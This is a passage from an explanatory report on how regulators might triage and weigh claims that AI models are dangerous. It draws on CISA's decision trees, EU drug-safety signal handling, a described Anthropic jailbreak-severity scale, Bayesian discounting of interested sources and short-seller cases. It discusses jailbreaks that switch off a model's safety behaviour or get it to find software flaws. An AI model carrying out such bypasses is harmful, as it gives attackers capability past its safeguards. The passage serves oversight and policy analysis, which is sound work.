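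## Deciding which claims to examine first

After the filters have removed duplicate and fabricated claims, a regulator will probably still have more than it can test at once. Officials then have to choose which to examine first, before anyone knows which are true. Triage means sorting the claims by urgency, based on how bad the harm would be if a claim were true and how soon it could happen.

Suppose officials estimate on the first day that one claim has a 5% chance of being true and that, if it is true, each week of inaction would cause $1 billion of harm. A second claim has a 50% chance of being true, but the harm would be $10 million a week. A week's delay would cost $50 million on average for the first claim and $5 million for the second, so officials should examine the first claim before the second, even though it is probably false.

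When ranking claims by expected harm, severity usually matters more than probability because it varies more. If one report in twenty is true, as at curl in its worst year, even a claim known to be true is only twenty times as probable as the average one. But the possible harms range from an embarrassing answer to thousands of deaths. It also makes sense to do a check that could settle a claim in an hour before starting a week-long test.

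Anyone can put "biological weapon" in a subject line, so officials should set aside the reporter's own rating of how severe a claim is. They should decide how soon to look at the claim based on their own judgment of its severity, and how much work to do based on the evidence. A frightening claim without evidence would then get a few hours of review immediately, and more only if that review found something.

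### Why the source should not set the order

Once an official has read a report, its contents should decide its place in the queue, and the reporter's record should only break ties between equally urgent claims. The source's identity affects how likely a claim is to be true but not how dangerous the model is, and at this stage likelihood usually matters less than severity. Ordering the queue by the source's rank would also favour companies whose executives have direct access to ministers, and those companies are often the developer's competitors or partners.

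The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software companies deal with newly found flaws, works roughly this way. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* tells analysts to presume a report is credible and look for reasons to disqualify it, because some wasted work is better than rejecting a true report. Most of the warning signs it lists are in the report itself, such as vagueness about which versions have the flaw or what an attacker would gain. Only a couple concern people's opinions or the reporter's history. Analysts also treat whether the flaw exists as a separate question from how bad the reporter says it is.

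CERT/CC declines reports that are not credible, according to its *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*, but it makes an exception if the possible harm is bad enough. Its decision table has analysts take up a report that is not credible if the flaw would affect several suppliers, threaten public safety, and give attackers an easily automated way to reach valuable targets.

### CISA's decision tree

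The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sorts software flaws with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. It uses a decision tree, in which an analyst answers a few questions in order and the answers lead to an outcome, with no points to add up. The guide by CISA (2022) sets out four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The answer is "none", "public PoC" (someone has published a way to exploit it) or "active".
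2. Could attackers reliably automate an attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
3. Would they get total control of the software or only partial control?
4. How much would it affect essential work and public well-being? The answer is "high" if the software directly provides an essential function, or if an attack could do irreversible harm, such as killing several people.

The mildest outcome is Track, which means watching the flaw and fixing it on the normal schedule. Track* means watching it more closely. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw earlier, and Act means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. For example, the outcome is Attend when a flaw has a published exploit that attackers could automate, gives them total control and affects essential work. If attackers start using the exploit, the outcome becomes Act.

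No combination of answers leads to Act unless somebody is already exploiting the flaw. That can be reasonable for software, where a late patch still protects everyone attackers haven't reached. It would be a bad rule for claims that a model helps people make biological weapons, because the first confirmed use could be the catastrophe.

CISA has since given more weight to flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to put off low-risk ones. It did so partly because AI is uncovering more flaws and leaving less time to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The new decision tree, in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, replaces the question about essential work with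 one about whether the system is exposed to the internet. If attackers could automate an attack on an exposed flaw and gain total control, the agency must fix it within three days, even if no one is known to have exploited it. If the attack would give only partial control, the agency has 14 days. Agencies have 60 days to fix some less urgent flaws and can leave the least urgent until the next major upgrade.

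These are deadlines for repairing known flaws. A regulator can use them, but would have to apply them to the earlier decision of whether to test a claim.

CISA also doesn't let its analysts answer "unknown". They must make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which CISA admits requires reliable historical evidence. There is little such evidence for claims that an AI model is dangerous, but the rule is still worth copying because answering "unknown" makes it easy to put off a difficult claim. An official who has to guess should write down the guess and the reason for it, so that a colleague can correct it later.

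### How the EU handles drug-safety signals

Drug regulators' problem is more like an AI regulator's, since they receive reports of harm that the product may not have caused. They use the term "signal" for a report or pattern worth checking because it suggests that a medicine may cause a new harm or that a known side effect has changed. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes how the EU handles signals.

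Staff first detect signals by searching reports of suspected side effects, clinical studies and the scientific literature. They then validate each signal by checking whether there is enough evidence to justify further analysis. They remove duplicate cases, look for other possible causes and find out whether the risk is already known. A lead assessor or lead country then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm the signal, which means that the EU's drug-safety committee should take it up. The medicine may still turn out to be harmless after a signal is confirmed.

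The committee then does a first analysis and sets priorities based on how severe and reversible the harm is, how many patients take the medicine, and what would happen to them if they stopped. In the final assessment step, it weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. If it needs data from the manufacturer, the company usually gets two months to reply and the committee another 60 days to assess the reply, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). With the 30 days for confirmation, the total is about five months.

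Five months would be far too long for a serious danger claim, but the EU can act faster. Staff reconsider a signal's priority at every step, and authorities can restrict a medicine before the assessment ends. A company that identifies a major problem needing urgent attention must report it within three working days. The agency asks companies not to use this route for lesser matters, to avoid overloading it.

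The European Medicines Agency also publishes a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause. According to its *Signal management* page, officials give reports of these conditions special attention whatever the statistics show. An AI regulator could publish a similar list, with models helping people make biological weapons near the top, so that staff know which claims they must examine without waiting for a second report.

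Drug regulators can often find a pattern by comparing many similar cases, but a claim that an AI model is dangerous may rest on a single conversation with it. Still, just as drug regulators ask what happens to patients who stop a medicine, officials should ask what happens to the people who depend on a model before they restrict it. The defenders who lost access to Fable 5 are one example.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

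SSVC and the EU's procedure are for software flaws and medicines. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale made for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. A person using it scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
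- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

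The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the scorer adds up the four axes, and the total gives a level of CJS-0, CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. The examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which is CJS-4, and help with a harmless example of a database attack like those in common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

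The scorer can't lower the calculated level, but can raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak's score depends on its date, even when the model does the same thing. Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge amount of software, and it became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because an attacker would have learned how to break into systems all over the world. The jailbreak would therefore score high. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0.

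The example also suggests that the rule against lowering a score applies only within a single assessment. A new assessment can produce a lower score once other tools have caught up.

As of early December 2026, the scale seems to have no later version, and no company or regulator seems to have formally adopted it.

### Objections to the scale

Anthropic benefits when jailbreaks of its models get low scores. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report's finding would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic has asked for criticism and lets scorers adjust a result only upwards. But the companies helping to draft the scale may not be much of a check, since several of them sell AI models and would also like low scores for their own.

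The rule against lowering scores doesn't help much at the first step. A scorer who judges the capability gain to be zero doesn't go on to score the other three axes. Because that one judgement can be enough to dismiss a claim, the developer shouldn't make it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the arrangement to software vendors keeping their own scoring systems, and suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so this is also an interested source, but the objection is sound. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), released by the think tank Center for a New American Security a few days before Anthropic published its scale, proposed that the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing body, reproduce jailbreaks, test them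 on other models and judge their severity. That would take the scoring away from developers, although the NSA was hardly neutral in the Fable 5 dispute.

Anthropic's scale also covers only hacking, as its name indicates. It is easier to agree on a scale for one field than for all of them, but a regulator can't use this one to decide whether to examine a hacking claim before one about pathogens. CNAS's four axes are broader. They cover how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it still works in long tasks that the model carries out by itself, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak. CNAS doesn't say how to combine the axes, so they are better as a checklist than as a score.

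Resilient Cyber's other main complaint is that the scale doesn't account for where a model is running. The same jailbreak is much worse in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software has a similar weakness, and CISA's new directive moved federal agencies away from it. A regulator using the CJS scale would have to add a question about which systems the model can access.

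I find the moving baseline the hardest problem.

 

If each new model is slightly better at hacking than the last and competitors catch up within months, a jailbreak of any one model will score low because the others can do nearly as much, even though attackers can do more and more with the models as a group. The public model with the weakest safeguards also sets the baseline for judging the others.

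Anthropic argues that blocking one model achieves little when attackers can use another, and that it takes a useful tool from defenders. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* makes a similar case. This is a good argument against restricting a single model over a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, but regulators can't use it to judge whether the whole industry has become more dangerous. To judge that, they should keep a second record of what jailbroken models can do in absolute terms and compare it from year to year.

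Adding up the scores on each axis can also hide one very bad result. A jailbreak that produces a single devastating flaw in widely used software, but takes an expert weeks and is known only to a trusted reporter, might score 4 for capability gain and nothing on the other axes. A public prompt that offers attackers only a little help might score 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others, for a total of 7. Anthropic anticipated this and lets a scorer raise the level when one output is severe enough to need a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The scorer has to choose to do so, but a regulator could make urgent review automatic for any top score in capability gain.

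### Four reports and their deadlines

A regulator could combine these methods by giving each claim a deadline for a first decision on whether to test it, ask for more information or set it aside. CISA's deadlines of three and 14 days are a reasonable start, with a one-day deadline added for claims of irreversible harm. No law sets such deadlines for claims that an AI model is dangerous, and a small agency might need longer ones.

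In the first case, a stranger writes that a public model gave complete instructions for making a dangerous virus, but attaches no transcript. The evidence is almost worthless, but the harm could be enormous and anyone can use the model, so the claim gets one day. An official asks the stranger for the transcript over a secure channel and asks the developer to preserve and search its logs. If neither produces anything within the day, the official records the claim as unresolved and moves on, but reopens it if a similar report comes in.

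The second claim is a complete report from a researcher who got past a public model's safeguards and had it find one type of software flaw. The technique worked in nine attempts out of ten, and a weaker public model found the same flaws. This claim has the best evidence of the four but the longest deadline, **14 days**, because it resembles an exposed flaw that attackers could automate for partial control. The official forwards the report to the developer at once and has an independent tester repeat the comparison. If the weaker model does just as well, the claim is rated CJS-0. If it doesn't, the jailbreak adds some capability and the deadline drops to three days.

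The third is a post with two million views claiming that a public model is "completely unlocked". It includes the prompt and screenshots of fairly mild answers. The number of views isn't evidence of danger, though the European Medicines Agency says that signals likely to cause public concern may deserve special attention. The post is urgent because anyone can copy the prompt. It gets **three days**, but a tester could try the prompt in an hour, so it makes sense to do that on Monday. If the prompt gets the model to help with something grave, the claim moves to the front of the queue. If the post had contained only the screenshots, 14 days would have been enough.

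In the fourth, an employee of a developer calls to say that an unreleased model did far better on internal hacking tests than the company has told the government. The caller has no documents, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks. Under CISA's new tree, the model would count as not exposed, which would usually mean a longer deadline, but it will count as exposed once it is released. The official should therefore count back from the release date. A deadline of **seven days** leaves two weeks to obtain and examine the test records, but if the release were tomorrow, the deadline would be today. The official should request the records of all the company's hacking tests, because asking only for the result the caller mentioned could reveal who called.

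## How far to discount a claim for its source

Once an official takes up a claim, its source starts to matter, because there may be little else to go on until a test comes back. If a competitor sent the warning, the official needs to know how often that competitor would send such a warning if it were false. The official shouldn't dismiss the warning just because it came from a rival, or believe it just because the rival is a serious company.

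A source's motive matters only through the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing this claim if it is true divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how to use it:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose officials put the chance that a new model has a particular danger at 2% before anyone complains. A rival would report the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In 1,000 such cases, 20 models are dangerous and the rival reports 18 of them. It also reports 294 of the 980 safe ones. Of its 312 reports, 18 (about 5.8%) are true.

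The official's odds that the danger is real have gone from 1:49 to 3:49. Now an independent laboratory reproduces the result, and the official judges that this was 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 60:49, a probability of about 55%.

These inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI companies raise false alarms about each other. But the exact figure for the rival's honesty matters less than one might expect. If the rival would make a false report only 10% of the time, its claim raises the probability to about 16%, compared with about 3% if it would do so 60% of the time. If a test then reproduces the result, these probabilities rise to 79% and 38%. Officials who can't agree about a rival's motives should therefore order the test without first settling that disagreement.

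A motive can also make a source more useful, since a rival has good reason to look hard for real dangers. The only problem is that it also reports too many false ones. An independent researcher might find and report a real danger just 30% of the time but raise a false alarm only 1% of the time. A report from that researcher is then 30 times as likely if the danger is real, and this ratio of 30 raises the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 2% to 38%. A competitor that complains about every launch has a ratio of 1, so its complaint provides no evidence even when it is right.

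Different parts of one claim can deserve different discounts, even when they come from the same source. A rival has little reason to invent a jailbreak that testers could try in an afternoon, but a strong reason to exaggerate what attackers would gain from it. So an official might mostly believe that the safeguards failed and still give almost no weight to the rival's opinion that the failure is dangerous.

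### When several companies report the same thing

A second company that repeats the rival's report adds almost no evidence. If it calls the regulator because it heard the news, it would be about as likely to call whether the news was true or false. The likelihood ratio of its call, given the first report, is therefore close to 1, and a probability of 55% stays at about 55%.

*Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) has an example from a legal case with two witnesses, Pelser and Wade. It calculates that, given Pelser's testimony, Wade's has value only to the extent that Pelser is not credible.

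Treating repeated claims as independent evidence can cause a large error. At least five other companies reportedly called officials after Amazon did. If all six companies had reached their conclusions independently, each with the rival's likelihood ratio of 3, a 2% prior would rise to 94%. If five were only repeating what the first had said, it would rise to 5.8%.

Many cases fall between these extremes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses log-odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up, to show that an independent report adds its full weight and a verbatim copy adds zero. When reports from one source agree, each further report adds an amount in between, which shrinks the more closely the reports depend on one another. According to the paper, a reader who discounts reports merely because they share a source also loses information. A company that reran Amazon's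 test itself would have supplied real evidence that the technique worked. But if it had also borrowed Amazon's judgement of how severe the result was, any mistake in that judgement would appear in both reports.

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a source as independent if what other sources report doesn't affect its own report. An official can check this by asking each caller when they first heard of the problem, who told them, and whether they had run any test before that. The official should also trace press reports and warnings from other agencies to their origin, since these may come from the same caller.

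### Starting from a confirmation rate

The 2% in the example is the chance of danger before anyone has made a claim. A confirmation rate, such as curl's roughly 15%, already reflects false reports, whatever people's reasons for sending them.

In the example, the rival's confirmation rate is 5.8%. An official who finds that figure in the agency's records should start there. The figure already reflects the ratio of 3, so the official must not apply that ratio again, which would give 16%. The opposite error is probably more common. If the official divides the odds by three because the source is a rival, the probability returns to 2%, its value before the report.

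Some adjustment is reasonable when the recorded rate covers a mixture of sources. An agency that confirms 15% of all reports may confirm a smaller share of those from competitors. It should then correct only for the difference between competitors and its average reporter. Keeping a separate rate for each kind of source would make this adjustment unnecessary, although a new agency will have too few cases for those rates to be reliable.

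### Evidence that officials can check

Officials usually hear about a test result before they see it, and this weakens the evidence more than people tend to expect. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, separates an event from someone's testimony about it, which may be false by mistake or on purpose. The paper's "lie factor" is the chance that the source reports the result when it didn't occur, divided by the chance that the source reports it when it did.

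Take a test that gives a certain result 80% of the time if a model is dangerous and 4% of the time if it isn't. An official who watches the test has evidence with a ratio of 20. If the official only hears about it from a source with a lie factor of 0.1, the calculation is:

(0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 + 0.1 × 0.96) ≈ 6

The testimony therefore raises a 2% prior to 11%, whereas watching the test would have raised it to 29%. A better test wouldn't help much. Even if the test never made an error, the likelihood ratio of the testimony could not exceed 10, which is 1 divided by the lie factor. Once the regulator matches the transcript against the developer's logs, or runs the test itself, the source's honesty about that result no longer matters.

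Evidence that is easy to check deserves somewhat more belief even before anyone checks it, because a source who expects to be caught has less reason to lie. But the source can still leave things out. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), following the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, defines a verifiable message as a set of possible states of the world that includes the actual one, so the message can be vague but must be consistent with the truth. If a rival runs 300 tests and sends officials a genuine transcript of the one that worked, they can check the transcript but may not learn about the other 299 tests unless they ask.

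### Claims against interest and denials

*A defense of Columbo* notes that the chance a source lies can depend on what the lie would be. A claim against the source's own interest therefore deserves more weight. Suppose an investor in the developer would report a real danger only 40% of the time, because doing so costs it money, and would report a false one 2% of the time. Its warning is then 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. One such warning raises a 2% prior to 29%, five times as high as the same warning from the rival would.

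The investor's silence is much weaker evidence, since the investor would stay silent about 60% of real dangers. Officials also have to know what the source's interest is. An investor may have sold its shares, or may earn more from a competing product than it stands to lose on the investment. Amazon's interests in the Fable 5 case were too mixed for anyone to simply apply the investor's ratio to it.

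The same discount applies to the developer's denial. If a developer would deny 95% of false claims and 80% of true ones, its denial lowers the 5.8% in the first example to only about 4.9%, because the developer would probably have issued it even if the claim were true. An official who heavily discounts the rival's claim but takes the denial at face value is correcting for only one party's interest.

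A developer's admissions deserve much more weight than claims that serve the speaker's interests. When Anthropic conceded that Amazon had found a way past a safeguard, officials had little reason to doubt the admission. Anthropic also said that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. That claim served its interests, so officials should have discounted it, but less than a bare denial, because others could repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

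### The intelligence services' two grades

Intelligence services have much longer experience than AI regulators with sources that have a stake in what they report. NATO still uses a system, now often called the Admiralty Code, that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content.

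| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter depends largely on the source's record, and the number on whether the information fits what other sources have reported. Analysts are supposed to choose the two independently. An implausible rumour from a dependable source might get B5, and a known liar's story that others have confirmed might get E1.

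Analysts have trouble judging a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review the research in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that people mostly gave the source and the information matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. Miron and colleagues found in 1978 that people may use the source's reliability as a cue to whether the information is true, but not the reverse. If officials judged danger claims this way, they would put too much trust in a weak report from a respected company and too little in a good transcript from a stranger.

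Readers of the grades are inconsistent too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains reports about two camps, with different grades such as A3 and C1, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. The captains also gave a probability for each combination of grades. In about a third of cases, these probabilities contradicted their earlier choice or didn't distinguish between the camps. Mandel and colleagues found in 2023 that people who rated the same item twice were less consistent when its two grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Kelly and colleagues caution that this study was small and that its scoring method may have exaggerated the effect.

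A regulator could still use the system, because it at least requires someone to write down two separate judgements instead of one impression, but it would need some changes. The letter mostly records past accuracy and has no separate place for motive, so a company with a good record could get a B even if it stood to gain billions from the claim. The form should state the source's interest separately. Most people who claim a model is dangerous will also be new to the regulator and get an F, which means only that their reliability is unknown, but a busy reader could easily mistake it for the worst grade.

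The number 1 is the most dangerous grade to give carelessly. It requires confirmation from other sources, and five companies repeating one report could look like confirmation. A regulator should reserve it for claims that someone has confirmed with separate evidence. The letter and number grades also do not combine into a probability. An official who reads "B3" still has to estimate how likely this source was to make this claim if it were false.

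### When opposing interests bring out the truth

All of this concerns one source at a time, but a regulator often hears from both a rival and the developer, and might hope that each will expose what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) works out when that hope is justified. It assumes that the parties can withhold information but can't successfully lie about it.

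One interested party can be a sufficient source of information if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and what each party wants. Suppose four developers have run the same hacking test, with scores from 1 for the least dangerous model to 4 for the most dangerous. If all of them kept quiet, a regulator would assume an average of 2.5, so the developers with scores of 1 and 2 would do better to publish. The average of the remaining two is 3.5, so the developer with a 3 also has a reason to publish. Only the developer with a 4 is left, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces this "unraveling" argument to Grossman and Milgrom and explains that it depends on an audience that infers the worst from silence.

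Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision maker needs less expertise and less scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If an official is about to clear a dangerous model, a rival who wants to prevent this will produce the missing test. If the official is about to restrict a safe model, the developer will produce the missing comparison. According to the article *Paul Milgrom*, both sides must also be equally well informed and have access to evidence that can prove the point. When interests are less opposed, competing sources aren't enough, and the regulator also needs informed scepticism.

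*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) extended the theory to parties that choose which tests to run. It found that ending collusion, adding parties or making their interests diverge further does not make the possible outcomes less informative overall, and tends to make them more informative. This is because any party can add information, but none can take away what another has revealed. There is an exception, in which competition brings out different information that is less useful for the decision at hand.

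Someone has to pay for tests of an AI model, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can help to have a separate investigator for each side. Suppose an agency pays a single investigator only when the findings change its decision. An investigator who finds evidence that a model is dangerous then has little reason to look for evidence that it is safe, because the two would cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. If the agency instead hires an advocate for each side and pays each one only for winning, both have a reason to keep looking. But each advocate also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side.

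### Where AI companies don't fit the theory

AI companies compete for customers, but they share an interest in keeping some dangers quiet. If every company's safeguards have the same weakness, a rival that reports it invites restrictions on its own model. Rivals are therefore probably quicker to report problems peculiar to one competitor than problems that affect the whole industry. Gentzkow and Kamenica's comparison of competing and colluding parties suggests that regulators lose information as a result, although companies with a common interest can stay quiet without colluding. Andy Jassy may have been an exception, since Herrera and Nolan's sources say he raised concerns about every leading developer's models. Regulators will depend more on employees and outside researchers to report dangers common to all the companies.

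The two sides also can't run the same tests. A developer can examine its model with the safeguards removed, search its logs, and start testing months before release. A rival can usually test only what the public can buy. Gentzkow and Kamenica say their results assume that every party can run any test, which isn't true if some have better access to certain kinds of information. So when a rival doesn't rebut a developer's claim about an unreleased model, officials can't treat that as agreement.

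A regulator can infer a bad result from a developer's silence when it knows the developer has a result. If the developer might not have run the test, its silence could mean that it doesn't know the answer, so a developer that fears a bad result can avoid the inference by not testing. The regulator should first ask whether the developer has run a given test, then ask for the result, and infer the worst only if the developer could have answered and refused.

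Evidence about dangerous models is hard to share. A transcript with instructions for making a pathogen can't go to every interested party, and a government may classify its own test results. But a developer can't correct errors in evidence it hasn't seen. An agreed outside reviewer could partly solve this problem.

More companies won't necessarily help when reporting is expensive. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that, under some conditions, when verifiable disclosure is costly, each party discloses less if it expects others to disclose more, and an additional party can leave the decision maker worse off. A competent danger report may take engineers weeks, so each of five rivals might leave the work to the other four. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the decision maker can process everything without effort, so worthless messages can't hide useful information. That assumption doesn't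 hold for the maintainers of curl, who have had to spend time sorting through worthless reports.

Officials who let the two sides question each other to fill these gaps may need safeguards. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. In the model, letting each party question the other to persuade the court that the other has withheld evidence makes the court's decisions worse unless there are appropriate safeguards. A regulator that lets a developer question a rival should therefore limit the questions to things it can verify, such as how many tests the rival ran and what the unreported ones found.

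## What happened when short sellers reported dangers

Short sellers profit when investors are alarmed, and there is a long public record of their claims. They borrow a company's shares and sell them, expecting the price to fall. If it does, they buy the shares back for less, return them to the lender and keep the difference after paying borrowing fees (Fortune, 2016).

Activist short sellers bet against a company and then publish a report on what they say is wrong with it. They profit only if the report alarms readers, and they usually say so in it. Rivals and business partners have more mixed motives and often complain in private, so it is harder to learn whether their claims proved true.

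### St. Jude's heart devices

On August 25, 2016, Carson Block's investment firm, Muddy Waters, reported that hackers could attack pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. The research came from MedSec, a security company that had taken it to Block three months earlier. Block agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016).

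Muddy Waters also predicted that St. Jude could lose about half its revenue for two years or more, and said the devices should be recalled, Fierce Biotech reported. It believed the news could also wreck St. Jude's $25 billion sale to Abbott Laboratories, according to Fortune (2017). St. Jude's shares fell 10% that day before closing down 5%, and about two weeks later they were still down 3%, Lincoln Daily News reported.

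The first independent check came within five days and cast doubt on Muddy Waters' report. The report had presented a photograph of error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) describes a working device that showed the same messages because researchers hadn't connected it to heart tissue. In *Correlation is Not Causation*, the Michigan team measured the device's electrical output and found that it kept pacing normally while the messages were on the screen. Kevin Fu, who spoke for the team, said they were not calling the report false, only "inconclusive". The researchers had no financial relationship with either side.

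St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation the following week. But the Michigan team had tested only one piece of evidence, and not the evidence for MedSec's most serious claim, that someone could use a St. Jude home monitor to send dangerous commands to a defibrillator from a distance.

That autumn, a team working for Muddy Waters' lawyers tested this claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who was on the team, describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. After watching MedSec's demonstration, the team took less than three hours to repeat it with a second monitor, controlling a defibrillator from several feet away. An interested party had paid for the test, but anyone with the same equipment could repeat it. The team didn't show an attack on many patients at once through St. Jude's own servers, which Green called "strictly hypothetical" because MedSec hadn't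 claimed to have found a way in.

On January 9, 2017, four and a half months after the report, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that the home monitor had security flaws. St. Jude released a patch the same day. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that Homeland Security rated the problem 8.9 out of 10 for severity but said an attacker would need to be highly skilled. Neither agency knew of any real attack. The FDA told patients to keep using the monitors because the health benefits outweighed the risk. Abbott had completed its purchase of St. Jude the week before.

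The pacemakers took longer. In August 2017 Abbott recalled about 465,000 of them (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). RAPS, a news service for regulatory professionals, calls this the FDA's first recall over cybersecurity. Muddy Waters could therefore say it had been right about a recall, but it didn't require removing any pacemakers. Patients visited a clinic for a software update that took about three minutes, according to the American Hospital Association (2017), and there were no known reports of patient harm.

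CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that the update could cause a device to lose its settings or stop working, and left doctors and their patients to decide whether to install it. The advisory rated the severity of the three flaws at 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1 out of 10, and said an attacker would have to be near the patient. The defibrillators got their update in April 2018, about 20 months after the first report. By then Abbott had settled its case against Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

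The central technical claim was true, but one prominent piece of evidence for it was bad, and the predicted commercial disaster never happened. An official who dropped the matter after reading the Michigan results would have missed real flaws, but believing every claim and having the devices switched off would have endangered patients who needed them. The best advice at the time came from Thomas Crawford, the Michigan team's cardiologist, who said patients should keep using their devices while independent researchers investigated.

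### AMD's processors

On March 13, 2018, CTS Labs, a small Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in processors made by AMD. It had given AMD less than a day's notice, although researchers commonly allow a manufacturer about 90 days to prepare a fix. CTS stated in a disclaimer that it might have an economic interest in the shares of companies it wrote about. The same day, the short seller Viceroy Research published an "obituary" for AMD, which claimed that AMD's shares were worth nothing and that it would have to file for bankruptcy.

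Many security experts suspected a stunt. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said the report looked more like stock manipulation than a security advisory. But CTS had paid Trail of Bits, an American security firm, to check the work before publication, and the firm's founder, Dan Guido, confirmed that the flaws were real. AMD agreed a week later and promised fixes.

The dispute was about how severe the flaws were. An attacker needed administrator access to a computer to use any of them, and someone with that access can already steal or destroy almost everything on it. The flaws could also help the attacker hide from security software and stay on the machine despite attempts to clean it. But that is a much smaller danger than Viceroy described, and Trail of Bits said that most users faced no immediate risk.

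The lack of notice was evidence about the short seller's motive, because a company that has had three months to prepare can announce the fix along with the flaw, which leaves a short seller little to profit from. But the lack of notice had no bearing on whether the flaws existed, and the experts who thought it did reached the wrong conclusion.

### Sudden acceleration in Teslas

In December 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor betting against Tesla's shares, petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall about half a million Tesla cars. From the agency's own public database, he had collected complaints in which drivers said their cars had accelerated without warning, often while parking. Tesla called the petition completely false and pointed out that it came from a short seller.

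NHTSA judged the petition on crash evidence rather than on who had filed it. Its investigators reviewed more than 200 crashes individually, using data the cars had recorded, such as how far the driver had pressed each pedal. In January 2021 the agency denied the petition. It had found no pedal, motor or brake fault that contributed to the crashes, and concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

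The crashes were real, but the cars didn't have the alleged defect. Sparks hadn't invented the complaints, and many drivers had sincerely reported the same thing, but drivers who confuse the pedals often believe they were braking. Collecting more complaints of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake, so the investigators needed a record that didn't depend on memory.

The review took about 13 months, although the law gives NHTSA 120 days to grant or deny such a petition. The cars stayed on sale throughout, which turned out well, but the delay would have been hard to defend if the defect had been real.

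### Wirecard and the German regulator

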